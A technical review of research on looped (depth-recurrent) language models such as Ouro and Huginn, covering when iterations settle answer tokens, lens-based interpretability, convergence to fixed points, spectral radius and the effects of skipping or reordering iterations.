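Averaged over the four sets, between 76% and 89% of answer tokens are decided at the first iteration in the Ouro models, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, compared with 33% in Huginn. Part of the gap arises because Huginn's iterations are smaller. It has used only 8 layers after one iteration, and by iterations 8 to 11, when 90% of its tokens are decided, it has used 36 to 48, about as many as the larger Ouro uses in one pass. Layer counts don't explain everything, though, because only a third of LoopUS's tokens are decided after 28 layers, while most of Rec-OLMo's are decided after 14.

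The figures for Parcae and Rec-OLMo may also make the first iteration look better than it is. Neither model has had instruction tuning, and both often repeat themselves, and the next word of a repeated sentence is easy to predict. In a separate test on safety prompts, Olszowiec and colleagues classed 52% of Parcae's answers and 36% of Rec-OLMo's as broken even without any intervention.

The loop keeps changing the predicted probabilities after the top token is final. In the six early-deciding models, 73% to 88% of the total change comes after that point, and the gap between the top two tokens keeps growing. Ouro's exit gate passes 50% only 3.2 to 4.1 iterations after the top token is final, on average.

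This is weaker evidence against step-by-step computation in the loop than it looks, because the models could write out their working. When a solution already contains "12 + 7 =", predicting the next token takes one easy sum, and predicting the words around it takes no arithmetic. A model that writes its steps down has less need to perform them inside the loop, so early decisions in such text can't show what the loop would do with a problem it had to solve without writing anything out.

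### Why Ouro still needs its later iterations

On GSM8K, Ouro-1.4B settles 85% of its answer tokens at the first iteration. But in the depth sweep, it solves 20.3% of the problems with one iteration and 79.0% with four. These results are compatible because some tokens matter more than others. In a 100-token solution, about 15 tokens would still be unsettled after the first iteration, and a few of those may be the results of calculations. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) examines questions such as "What color is in Bob's box?", where Ouro's top answer is wrong at iteration 1 and right at iteration 3.

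The readings also come from full runs, so they leave out the errors that a truncated run passes on to later tokens. If the top token after the first iteration is 18 and the full run outputs 19, this counts as one late decision, but the model still predicts the next token with the correct 19 in its context.

Most of the late changes must still make no difference to whether the solution is correct. If each token had an independent 15% chance of changing after the first iteration, and every change corrected a fatal error, a one-iteration run would produce a correct 100-token solution less than once in ten million attempts. But Ouro solves one problem in five with a single iteration. Presumably many of the changes only replace one suitable phrase with another, or they cluster in the harder problems. Olszowiec and colleagues don't report which tokens the models decide late, which would be more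 informative about steps than the overall percentage.

### Which iteration reads the prompt best

An answer token shows only whether an iteration's prediction matches that of the final iteration. To measure accuracy, Olszowiec and colleagues used the prompt, where the true next token is known, and checked how often each iteration predicted it. They ran Ouro for six iterations, two more than in training. The accuracies below are averaged over five sets of prompts, and the last two columns compare the first iteration with the last.

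| Model | Accuracy at iteration 1 | Best | Last | Best iteration, by set | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 53.4% | 60.5% | 58.0% | 3–4 | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 56.1% | 60.4% | 60.2% | 4 | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 48.4% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 1 or 5 | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 47.6% | 48.6% | 45.2% | 1–4 | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| LoopUS-1.7B | 24.0% | 42.1% | 42.0% | 2–12 | 20.1% | 2.1% |
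| Parcae-1.3B | 36.8% | 40.4% | 40.2% | 2–8 | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| Rec-OLMo | 43.7% | 45.5% | 45.3% | 2–7 | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| Huginn | 45.4% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 8–16 | 19.1% | 2.5% |

Base Ouro peaks at or just before its trained depth. The re-read loops reach a plateau and stay there. Of these, Huginn improves by far the most, and 95% of its improvement is complete by iterations 8 to 10.

The Thinking models lose more correct predictions than they gain. The smaller one predicts the wording of GSM8K problems best at iteration 5, so Olszowiec and colleagues overstate the decline when they say that these models get worse with every iteration. Some of the decline could come from the two iterations beyond trained depth, but on the simple sums and the safety prompts both models do best at iteration 1, well within that depth. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking still solves far more olympiad problems with four iterations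 than with one, so the decline isn't a loss of problem-solving ability. Perhaps fine-tuning on long chains of reasoning adapted the later iterations to writing solutions and made them worse at predicting how somebody else will word a question, but nobody has tested this.

### Settled answers and right answers

Many of the answer changes between loop iterations replace one wrong answer with another. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, gave Huginn 128 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, recorded the most probable answer label after each of 32 iterations, and compared it with the final answer and the correct one.

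| Huginn's answer after iteration | Wrong, later right | Right, later wrong | Wrong, later a different wrong answer | Same as the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 10 | 31 | 62 |
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 30 | 67 |
| 8 | 18 | 12 | 26 | 72 |
| 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 108 |
| 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 120 |

Of the 128 answers, 61 changed after the fourth iteration, but only 24 of those ended up right. Another 7 went from right to wrong, so the net gain was 17 questions, or 13 percentage points. Changes after iteration 16 lost slightly more correct answers than they gained. On ARC-Challenge, Huginn finished with 27 correct answers out of 128, fewer than the 32 expected from guessing, so the changes in its answers there carry little information.

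How early Huginn appears to settle on an answer also depends on how the question is asked and scored. For 32 questions from each test, Luo and Yu removed the list of options from the prompt and scored the full text of each answer instead of its label. Averaged over iterations 8, 16 and 24, the share of answers that differed from the final one fell from 36% to 7% on MMLU and from 34% to 6% on ARC-Challenge. This makes small differences between models' decision iterations hard to interpret.

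Luo and Yu also work out when an answer can survive large changes in the scores. Let option a lead at iteration t, let g_b be its lead over a rival b, and let u_b be the amount by which b gains on a before the end. Option a stays in front exactly when

u_b < g_b for every rival b.

If three options score 5, 3 and 1 at one iteration and finish at 6, 4.5 and 3, every score has risen by at least 1, but the first option still leads, with its gaps over the others shrinking only from 2 to 1.5 and from 4 to 3. In this way, most of the change in Ouro's or Parcae's probabilities can come after the decision. In Huginn, even the differences between options nearly stop changing. On MMLU, the mean squared change in these differences over four iterations was 0.61 early in the loop (starting from iterations 4 to 7) and 0.003 late in it (starting from 24 to 27).

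### Looking inside an iteration

All the readings of Ouro so far come from the ends of iterations, and in the larger model 48 layers lie between one reading and the next. Wang and Reid read the layers in between with a Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in a later state changes when each number in an earlier state changes slightly. For layer v and a later target t, they averaged this matrix over 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text:

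J = average of ∂h(t)/∂h(v)

Multiplying a state at layer v by J estimates its contribution to the state at t, and the output matrix can decode this estimate. A lens aimed at Ouro's final output showed only punctuation in the first three iterations, so Wang and Reid fitted a separate lens for each iteration, aimed at the end of that iteration. In Huginn, a lens worked only within about two iterations of its target.

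In Ouro-2.6B, answers became readable at different iterations for different questions. For the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" was already the top token at the end of iteration 1. For the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the middle layers decoded to "boots", "footwear" and "shoe" in iteration 1, then "Italy" in iteration 2. For 47 + 38, the state at the end of iteration 2 decoded to "eighty", but the middle layers settled on the answer only in iteration 4.

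The boot riddle supports the step hypothesis because it shows the kind of intermediate result that Lu and colleagues looked for in Huginn. The word "Italy" is not in the prompt and appears after a literal reading of the question. "Eighty" is more ambiguous, since it could be the tens part of 85 or a first approximation. Wang and Reid chose these prompts by hand, and their broader measurement looks more like refinement. On Wikipedia text, the top token after iteration 3 matched the final one in 92% of cases. They cite Ouro's exit gate as further evidence that the computation is mostly complete by iteration 3, although the gate assigns 49% probability to stopping only at iteration 4.

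When Huginn was asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, Tokyo became readable at iterations 2 to 3 and remained readable through all 16. On a version of the boot riddle that asked about the currency before 2002, Huginn answered with the euro, and Italy hardly appeared at any layer. Ouro answered correctly with the lira. The number of places in Ouro's network with traces of "euro" fell from 259 to 188 between the second and last iterations, while the number with traces of Italy rose from 177 to 390 over the whole loop. Italy therefore grew stronger as the answer formed, whereas the current node in a walk on a map fades after it has been used.

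The lens is built from each state's influence on later states, so it can't show information that the model holds but isn't using for the next token.

### Changing a concept or the prompt mid-loop

Wang and Reid also used the lens to intervene on Ouro. In 192 trials, they took a prompt whose answer depends on an intermediate concept, such as a country, and replaced that concept's direction in the hidden state with another's. When they did this in iterations 2, 3 and 4, the answer changed to match the new concept in 38% of trials. The model therefore uses the concepts that the lens reads, at least some of the time.

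Changing a single iteration worked less often, in 21% of trials for iteration 2, 29% for iteration 3 and 25% for iteration 4. In the trials where the change in iteration 2 failed, the new answer had a median rank of 7 at the end of that iteration but 44 by the end of the loop, when the original answer ranked first again. Later iterations had reversed the change, and because Ouro receives the prompt only once, they must have used other parts of the hidden state to do so. This ability to recover is limited. Ouro kept all 42 of its correct answers when Wang and Reid deleted one concept's direction in iteration 2, but only 6 when they deleted the ten directions that best described each state. Deleting ten random token directions left at least 87% of answers intact.

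An experiment on Huginn changed the prompt itself partway through the loop. From a chosen iteration onward, the loop received the embedding of a different prompt, while the hidden state was not edited directly. The experiment used three pairs of prompts that differed in one word. In all 30 combinations of prompt and starting iteration, Huginn gave the new prompt's answer, even when only four of the 16 iterations remained after the switch. The old answer lost its high rank within about two iterations of the switch, and the new one ranked near first within about four.

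Another experiment weakened the injected prompt instead of replacing it. At a quarter of the normal strength or less, the model's predicted next token changed for all eight prompts, even when only the last four iterations received the weaker signal. This result is harder to interpret, because such a weak input is unlike anything in training, and that alone might disrupt the loop. Replacing the prompt avoids this problem because each prompt is a normal input.

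Huginn behaves here like the rule x ← x/2 + e when e changes partway through, and its state moves toward the new fixed point from its current value. A procedure spread over all 16 iterations could not have restarted with only four left. The model could still work in steps over fewer iterations, because four iterations apply 16 looped layers, which may well be enough to find a country and then its capital.

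## Measuring convergence in looped language models

Huginn moved to a new answer whenever the injected prompt changed, as it would if each prompt had its own fixed point. Researchers have also looked for fixed points directly by measuring how far the hidden state moves over many iterations. The state nearly stops moving in loops that re-read the prompt at each iteration, but it keeps drifting in the smaller Ouro model.

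### Distance from iteration 128

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) ran four models for 128 iterations: Ouro-1.4B, Huginn, a Parcae model with 770 million parameters, and a retrofitted Llama. The last began as an ordinary Llama with about a billion parameters. Its developers looped six of its layers, kept four layers before the loop and four after it, and trained the result further, much as they did with Rec-OLMo.

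The test texts were 256 GSM8K questions, each followed by its reference solution, so the models only read and wrote nothing. For each layer l of the looped block and each iteration r, Blayney and colleagues measured the distance

d(l, r) = ‖h(l, r) − h(l, 128)‖

between the state after that layer and the state after the same layer at iteration 128, which stands in for the fixed point. In Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama, the distance fell rapidly and the state then stayed almost where it was. Ouro kept drifting and reached no fixed point.

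The distance is zero at iteration 128 by construction, so it shrinks even for a state that never stops moving. The models differ in how early it shrinks. At iteration 64, a state moving in a straight line at constant speed would still have half the distance to go, while a converging state has almost none.

The size of each update is a poorer guide to convergence. Ouro's updates also shrink to a low level, although its state does not converge. Even updates that shrink toward zero can have a sum that grows without limit, as is the case for 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

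*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) calls a fixed point locally stable if every state within a small distance of it converges back to it. An undisturbed run can't establish local stability. The paper also treats a fixed point as a sign that the model has completed its reasoning, but a loop that only refines a first guess also reaches a fixed point.

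### A constant cycle inside the block

A fixed point of the whole block does not mean that its layers have stopped doing anything. Suppose the block applies layers B₁ to Bₖ in order, and that h* is a fixed point:

Bₖ(… B₂(B₁(h*)) …) = h*

Let y = B₁(h*) be the state after the first layer. Applying the remaining layers to y gives h*, by the equation above, and applying B₁ to h* gives y again. So y is a fixed point of the same cycle of layers starting from the second layer. Repeating the argument gives every layer its own fixed point. The proof also holds with input injection, because the injected prompt is the same at every iteration.

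These points can lie far apart. For example, if a block has one layer that adds 3 and a second that halves the result, its fixed point is 3, since (3 + 3)/2 = 3, but the state alternates between 3 and 6 from layer to layer. Blayney and colleagues found such cycles in the models that converge. These cycles would also explain why Huginn's decoded words swung up and down every four layers, in the same pattern at each iteration.

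Once the states repeat, attention has to repeat as well. A layer computes its attention weights from its input, with the same matrices at every iteration, so identical inputs give identical weights. For inputs that are merely close, Blayney and colleagues prove a bound. If X and X′ are a layer's inputs at two successive iterations, then

‖attention(X) − attention(X′)‖ ≤ (b κ / √d) ‖X − X′‖

where b limits the size of the inputs, κ is the size of the matrix that turns them into attention scores, and d is the width of an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer). None of these constants depends on the iteration, so attention stops changing when the state does. A loop in this condition can't look up anything new. If it was following a chain of references through the prompt, reading a different token at each iteration, it must have finished.

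Blayney and colleagues compared attention patterns over eight iterations in all four models. Each layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern at other iterations. This was true even of Ouro, so similar attention over a few iterations does not imply a fixed point.

### Input injection and the spectral radius

Why do some loops converge? Part of the answer is visible in a simplified update. Blayney and colleagues write one iteration as

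x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R(x(t), e)

where x is the hidden state, e is the embedded prompt, and A and B are matrices. R contains everything nonlinear, including attention and the feed-forward networks. If we drop R, the fixed point is x* = (I − A)⁻¹ B e, with I the identity matrix, and the distance from it obeys

x(t) − x* = Aᵗ (x(0) − x*)

The distance shrinks to zero from every starting state exactly when the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. The halving loop x ← x/2 + e is a one-dimensional example, with A = 1/2.

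Without input injection, a loop of ordinary layers that add their output to an unscaled state has A = I. Its spectral radius is exactly 1, so the linear part does not shrink the state. With injection, a learned matrix combines the old state with the prompt, and A is the part of that matrix that acts on the old state. Blayney and colleagues prove that for wide models the usual random initialisation makes the spectral radius of A less than 1, so the linear part of these loops tends to be stable when training starts.

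Training appears to leave them there. The measured radius was 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, 0.45 in a retrofitted TinyLlama and 0.52 in a retrofitted OLMo-2. At about 0.5, the linear part alone would reduce a distance to roughly a thousandth in ten iterations. But these numbers don't prove convergence, because R also depends on the state. In one dimension, if A is 0.5 but R rises by 0.8 for every unit of x, each iteration multiplies a distance by 1.3.

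For Huginn, the same matrix has a radius of 0.24, but Blayney and colleagues warn that the analysis doesn't strictly apply to Huginn or Ouro. Both models rescale the state to a standard size during the loop by dividing it by its own length, so the old state no longer enters the next one through a fixed matrix.

Blayney and colleagues also looped untrained 12-layer models with random weights, using the various normalisation schemes of the released models, to separate the effects of design from those of training. None was stable without input injection, and most became stable with it, though Ouro's scheme did not. One design without injection seemed to converge when they measured only the direction of the state, because the state was growing so large that each update barely changed its direction.

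### Setting the radius by hand

Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of the radius, because the models differ in many other ways. Blayney and colleagues therefore trained small Parcae-style models with 140 million parameters in which a single number, ρ, replaced the matrix A. They set ρ to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0, and trained one more model with Parcae's usual learned values. They varied the number of training iterations at random around a mean of 8, with a maximum of 16. After training, they ran the models for up to 128 iterations.

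With ρ = 1.0, the hidden state kept growing, and the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose beyond the trained depths. In the stable models, the size of the state and the perplexity held steady. The linear part of the update helps explain the difference. Every iteration adds a copy of B e to the state. With ρ = 1.0, earlier copies never fade, so 128 iterations add up to 128 copies. With ρ = 0.25, each copy shrinks to a quarter of its size at every later iteration, so the total never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33 copies.

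This experiment varied contraction directly, and it is the best evidence that a contracting update protects a model from overthinking. All of these models received the prompt at every iteration and were trained at random depths, yet the one with ρ = 1.0 still deteriorated. Random depths therefore can't fully explain Huginn's long plateau, although Huginn's training did include some runs far deeper than 16 iterations. The experiment measured text prediction in very small models, so it doesn't show whether forcing a loop to contract helps or hurts reasoning, which Blayney and colleagues also leave open.

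### How training produces a fixed point

Input injection doesn't guarantee convergence after training either. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained 100-million-parameter models at a fixed five iterations, then ran them for 64. They varied whether each iteration received the prompt and whether gradients passed back through all five iterations or only the last two.

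| Prompt at every iteration | Training signal passes through | Perplexity at 5 iterations | Perplexity at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | all 5 | 20.6 | 26.1 |
| yes | last 2 | 22.3 | 22.7 |
| no | all 5 | 39.9 | 9,349 |
| no | last 2 | 1,046 | 37,860 |

Injection alone kept the damage at 64 iterations moderate. The model barely changed only when injection was combined with a shortened training signal, but this combination lowered accuracy somewhat at the trained depth. Huang and colleagues also froze the embeddings and prelude of the models without injection, which may explain part of those models' poor scores.

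Huang and colleagues offer an explanation that bears on the step hypothesis. When the training signal reaches only the last two iterations, training does not reward the earlier ones for preparing anything specific. It teaches the last two to turn whatever state they receive into a good prediction, which favours states that further iterations leave unchanged. Without injection, only the early iterations carry the prompt, and the model loses it.

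If this is right, the training that produces fixed points also makes long procedures harder to learn. That fits the trouble Zhou and colleagues had training models with a shortened signal. Huginn's training signal was also shortened, which may be one reason the model settles and nobody has found a long chain of intermediate results in it.

### One iteration as a whole transformer

Blayney and colleagues argue that a looped model often repeats, at every iteration, the stages that an ordinary transformer tends to go through from its first layer to its last. In an ordinary transformer, early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers hold the representation most useful for classifying a text, and late layers refine the prediction of the next token. Their work supports reading an iteration as a pass through these stages, rather than as a single step of reasoning or a small correction.

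Their main evidence is a mixing score for each layer. For a text of T tokens, let H(i) be the entropy of the attention weights at position i, which is zero if all the attention goes to one token and reaches its maximum, log i, if it spreads evenly over the i visible tokens. The score is the average

M = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ H(i)/log i, for i = 2, …, T

A position that can attend to four tokens and divides its attention equally between two of them contributes 0.5 to the score. Plotting the score against the layer gives a profile of the model. Blayney and colleagues correlated each iteration's profile with that of an ordinary transformer.

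| Looped model | Ordinary model used for comparison | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | Parcae trained with one iteration | 0.81 |
| Ouro-1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 |
| Huginn | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 |

The two highest correlations overstate how closely one iteration resembles a full transformer. Both profiles include the prelude and coda, which run only once and make up 8 of the 14 layers in the retrofitted Llama and 12 of the 18 in Parcae. The retrofitted model also inherited its layers from the Llama it is compared with. Blayney and colleagues say that its loop repeats only the middle stages, while the prelude and coda handle the beginning and the end. Ouro has no prelude or coda and was trained from scratch, so it is the proper test of whether one iteration repeats the full depth of a transformer. Its correlation is moderate, at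 0.64 for the first iteration and 0.47 on average.

Other measurements of Ouro support the same conclusion. On multiple-choice science questions, linear probes were most accurate in the middle layers of the block, while the logit lens became more accurate towards the end. In later iterations, the logit lens's accuracy fell in the first layers, which converted a nearly finished prediction back into some other form, and recovered in the last layers, which restored it. In the larger Ouro, each half of the 48-layer block matches a complete Llama model. Its developers built it by duplicating the smaller model's 24 layers, so four iterations take it through the stages eight times.

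Ouro's training might have caused the repetition, since the model had to predict the next token after every iteration. Blayney and colleagues checked this with models that always ran four iterations and were trained only on their final output. These models also developed stages that recurred in each iteration, though the researchers caution that the models were very small.

A looped model can repeat the same stages in each iteration and still perform a different step each time. The stages describe the kind of work a layer does, not the content it works on, and a complete transformer can look up a fact. When Ouro decoded "the country shaped like a boot" as footwear in iteration 1 and as Italy in iteration 2, the layers may have gone through the same stages both times with different content.

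Huginn is the exception, with a profile unlike that of any ordinary transformer Blayney and colleagues know of. They attribute this to the rescaling of its state within every layer, which prevents massive activations, a few very large numbers in the state. In ordinary transformers, these activations drive the change from one stage to the next. When the researchers removed them from the retrofitted Llama by setting the output of one feed-forward network to zero, its stages no longer resembled those of the ordinary Llama. This shows that the retrofitted Llama needs massive activations for its stages, but it doesn't establish that their absence explains Huginn's profile.

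Huginn's block also has only four layers, which leaves little room for a full set of stages. The accuracy of linear probes on its states rose steeply for about ten iterations and then levelled off, so Huginn may need many iterations to do the work that an ordinary model does in one pass.

Whether the stages persist beyond the trained depth depends on whether the state converges. The retrofitted Llama repeated its profile at every depth tested, while Ouro's profile drifted away from the one it had learned. In the small models with a fixed ρ, the profile at later iterations stayed close to that of iteration 16, the deepest in training, when ρ = 0.25, but drifted when ρ = 1.0. This gives a more specific explanation of Ouro's collapse on GSM8K, which is that its layers no longer perform the computations they learned in training.

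### Settling within a normal run

A run of 128 iterations is far outside normal use for most of these models. Olszowiec and colleagues measured convergence at more usual depths, in the same eight models whose decision iterations they measured. For each token, they divided the average size of the last third of the updates by that of the first third, and counted the token as settled if the ratio was below 0.25.

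| Model | Answer tokens that settle |
|---|---|
| Parcae-1.3B, Rec-OLMo, Huginn | 98–100% |
| LoopUS-1.7B | 100% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 93–96% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 86–92% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 40–62% |
| Ouro-1.4B | 10–19% |

The ranges cover mathematics problems, simple sums, and a mix of harmful and harmless requests. The exact threshold matters only for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, whose average ratio is just above it, at 0.28 to 0.30. In Ouro-1.4B, the last updates are still about half as large as the first.

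Carry loops can evidently slow down too. LoopUS has a built-in gate that smooths its updates, but Ouro-2.6B's state slows down without one. Each of Ouro-2.6B's iterations contains twice as many layers, which may matter.

Settling in this sense is a much weaker property than reaching a fixed point. Ouro ran for six iterations, which gives five updates, so its ratio compares the size of the fifth update with that of the first. A state whose updates shrink to a fifth of their original size and then stay that size would count as settled, but could still move any distance over further iterations. This seems to matter in practice. About nine in ten of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's tokens settle within six iterations, but its score on olympiad problems fell by almost half between four iterations and eight.

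Olszowiec and colleagues found almost no tendency for looped models to settle later on harder mathematics problems, as they should if a loop kept changing its state only for as many steps as a problem needed. Between the easiest and hardest of five difficulty levels, the share of settled tokens changed by less than 3 percentage points in every model. However, the models wrote out their working, so a harder problem may have led to a longer text whose individual tokens were no harder. Difficulty did have an effect on Huginn in bare arithmetic, where its top token changed 1.3 times per answer token with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers.

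### Attention heads that keep their roles

Olszowiec and colleagues also asked whether an attention head does different jobs at different iterations, such as attending to the previous word in one and a distant fact in the next. They described each head in the last looped layer by eight statistics, including how much it attends to the first token, how far back it looks on average, and how widely it spreads its attention. They then divided the change in a head's statistics across iterations by the typical difference between two heads. A ratio of 0 means the head's role stays fixed, while a ratio of 1 means the head differs between iterations as much as two heads typically differ from each other.

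The ratio ranged from 0.02 in Rec-OLMo to 0.44 in Ouro-1.4B. About half of the movement was common to all heads, and without it Ouro-1.4B's ratio fell to 0.24. The remaining movement in the carry loops was nearly identical across prompts, so it looks like a standard adjustment for each iteration rather than a response to the problem. The clearest change in Ouro-1.4B came between iterations 1 and 2, when almost all heads began to attend to the first token.

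This rules out a loop in which the heads exchange roles, but it gives little evidence about whether the iterations carry out successive steps of a computation, because the eight statistics don't measure which words a head reads. If the task is to follow a path on a map, for example, one head could look up the next node at every iteration, keeping the same role while its target changes.

Another of their tests shows that the target can change. Each prompt contained a sentence stating the answer, followed by the question. In Ouro-1.4B, the attention from the last prompt token to that answer was 0.12 times what it would be if attention were spread evenly at iteration 1, and about twice the even share by iteration 3. In Huginn it rose more gradually, from 0.43 to 2.04 times the even share, while in Parcae and Rec-OLMo it stayed near the even share throughout.

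### Tokens that settle at different iterations

Averages over a text hide large differences between its tokens. Huang and colleagues traced single tokens in one of their 100-million-parameter models, which follows Huginn's design but has a two-layer loop and a mean trained depth of five. They counted a token as converged once every later update, up to iteration 32, changed its state by less than 2%. Almost all tokens converged, but at different iterations, and some did so before tokens earlier in the text.

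The rank correlation between a token's position and the iteration at which it converged was only 0.14. If the loop passed results along the text from token to token, earlier tokens should converge first, as they did in the rule-following models of Zhou and colleagues. The weak correlation suggests that the model doesn't usually process text this way, although ordinary text rarely requires it to.

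Geiping and colleagues saw that convergence in the released Huginn was uneven across tokens. When the model was given a question about wronging someone, the states for the key words of the question and the start of the reply took longest to approach their values at iteration 128. Three identical dots in the same text each behaved differently, so convergence depends on context as well as on the token itself.

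Geiping and colleagues also let Huginn stop iterating once its predicted probabilities had almost stopped changing, and compared the number of iterations it used across MMLU subjects. It used 3.5 more iterations, on average, for questions about moral scenarios than for high school mathematics. One might expect the opposite if iterations were steps of reasoning. The number of iterations may depend more on how long several continuations remain plausible than on how many steps the answer needs.

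### Curved paths, orbits and drifts

Unlike the halving loop, looped transformers do not approach their fixed point in a straight line. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, trained a 12-layer model the size of the smallest GPT-2 with three separate loops, one over layer 4, one over layers 5 and 6, and one over layer 7. Within each loop, the updates shrank rapidly over 5 to 10 iterations. The cosine of the angle between successive updates settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, so each update turned 50 to 60 degrees from the previous one and the state moved along a tightening curve.

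Pappone and colleagues contrast these small refinements with a larger drift between one loop and the next. The weights change between loops, so the drift isn't evidence that iterations of the same block do different things. They measure the drift as the distance the state jumps between two loops, divided by the average update inside the earlier loop. This ratio was well above 1, but it depends on how many iterations the loop runs. If the updates are 8, 4, 2 and 1, their average is 3.75, and a jump of 10 gives a ratio of 2.7. Four more iterations, each halving the update again, would raise the ratio to 5.0 even if the jump stayed the same.

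The states of some tokens in Huginn do not seem to converge. Geiping and colleagues projected the paths of single tokens onto the few directions in which the states vary most. Many paths converged to a point, but others orbited, such as that of the "3" in a word problem about a three-egg omelette. A few drifted in one direction, and they suggest that the model could use this drift to count its iterations. A step-by-step loop would need such a counter, but they did not test whether Huginn uses one. The same orbits and drifts appeared from different random starting states, so they do not come from the initial noise.

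Blayney and colleagues measured how common these paths are. Across the GSM8K test set, about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. The share rose to 0.14% with the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their pictures of orbits. That prompt describes Huginn as a careful and deliberate assistant. Replacing it with the same number of padding tokens gave 0.05%, so length alone does not account for the rise. The retrofitted Llama had practically no such tokens.

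The counts depend on a generous definition of a fixed point, which Blayney and colleagues tuned by eye. A token counts as having reached a fixed point if the cosine between its state and its final state is 0.95 or more in at least 90% of the iterations. At that threshold, two states of equal length can differ by up to 32% of their length. An orbit smaller than that would be counted as a fixed point, so the 0.02% includes only larger orbits.

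## Skipping, repeating and reordering iterations

Skipping an iteration should do no harm once the loop has stopped changing its state. But all iterations share their weights, so skipping can't isolate a particular one, and we learn little from a harmless skip about how the loop reached its answer.

### Why it doesn't matter which iteration is missing

Let G be one iteration with the prompt held fixed, G(h) = F(h, e). Running the loop T times turns h(0) into G^T(h(0)). If the experimenter skips iteration j, the loop applies G j − 1 times before the gap and T − j times after it:

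G^(T−j)(G^(j−1)(h(0))) = G^(T−1)(h(0))

If every iteration applies the same map to all token positions, skipping any one of T iterations is the same as running T − 1 iterations, repeating any one is the same as running T + 1, and swapping any two changes nothing.

For example, suppose the model has a budget of four iterations for the four-hop walk 3→11→6→2→9. If the second iteration is skipped, the third receives (11, 3) and makes the hop from 11 to 6. The fourth then makes the hop from 6 to 2, so the loop ends at (2, 1). Skipping any other single iteration leads to the same end state.

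| Change to the loop | Answer with a budget of 4 | Answer with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | 9 |
| skip any one | 2 | 9 |
| skip any two | 6 | 9 |
| repeat any one | 9 | 9 |
| exchange any two | 9 | 9 |

An experimenter who tested the loop with only four iterations would conclude that every iteration is necessary. With ten iterations, each one would seem unnecessary, including the four that perform the computation. The loop follows the same rule in both cases, and only the number of spare iterations differs.

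Trained models can behave like this walk. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), looped models learned to follow a permutation, a rule that sends each item in a set to another. In most training runs, they took about one hop per iteration when they had enough iterations and several when they did not. Skipping an iteration should therefore make a model lose several hops if it has too few iterations to take them one at a time.

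The identity also makes some experiments unnecessary. On GSM8K, Ouro-1.4B scores about 3 points lower with three iterations than with four, so skipping any one of the four for every token should lower its score by the same amount.

### Where the identity fails

Some models feed the iteration number to the block. *Byte Language Models* (2026) describes LoopFormer as conditioning each pass on a normalised time and a step size. In such models, iterations 2 and 3 apply different functions, so skipping iteration 2 may not have the same effect as skipping iteration 3.

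Stored keys and values can also make a computation depend on a particular iteration. Suppose earlier tokens ran all four of Ouro's iterations and a new token skips the second. If the new token reads the vectors stored at iterations 1, 3 and 4, its result can differ from that of a token that stops after three iterations and reads those stored at 1, 2 and 3. The difference is small near a fixed point, where successive iterations store nearly the same vectors. Huang and colleagues let every iteration read only the final vectors of earlier tokens. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50.3% to 47.9% for a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained at varying depths, and from 50.6% to 21.2% for one trained at a fixed depth of five. They also cite a collapse in Ouro, but Zhu and colleagues saw almost no loss when Ouro reused the vectors from its fourth iteration, so the outcome may depend on details of the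 set-up.

Skipping iterations at only one token position is another exception, because the other positions keep changing and may read from the stopped one. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained models with a small extra layer that decides when each token stops. A stopped token leaves no key and value vectors for the iterations it skips. When later tokens had nothing to read from the stopped token for those iterations, a model with 370 million parameters predicted text worse, by 0.035 bits per byte, than a model without the extra layer that ran the same number of iterations on average. When later tokens could read the stopped token's last vectors instead, the model predicted better, by 0.020. Most of the damage therefore came from the missing vectors rather than from the skipped computation.

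The layers inside a block have different weights, so their order can matter even though the order of iterations doesn't. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) swapped layers in the middle of several models that each apply 24 layers in total. A model that ran one four-layer block six times lost far more accuracy than an ordinary transformer at predicting the last word of a passage and at tracing variable assignments. A model with four separate layers before its loop and four after was about as robust as the ordinary transformer, so looping alone doesn't make a model sensitive to layer order. Without a prelude or coda, the looped block must also perform the functions of the first and last layers, which may be why disturbing it does more harm.

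### Blindness at a fixed point

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* that a family of tests can't detect what a loop did before it settled. If the loop reaches a fixed point h* after τ iterations and has at least k iterations left, skipping any k of those remaining iterations doesn't change the output. Comparisons of hidden states, features extracted from them, or Jacobians from one state to the next also show perfect agreement between iterations after τ. Both results hold regardless of what the loop did before τ.

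Since G(h*) = h*, applying G to h* any number of times gives h*, so the run with the skip and the run without it end in the same state. The features and Jacobians depend only on the current state, which is the same at every iteration after τ.

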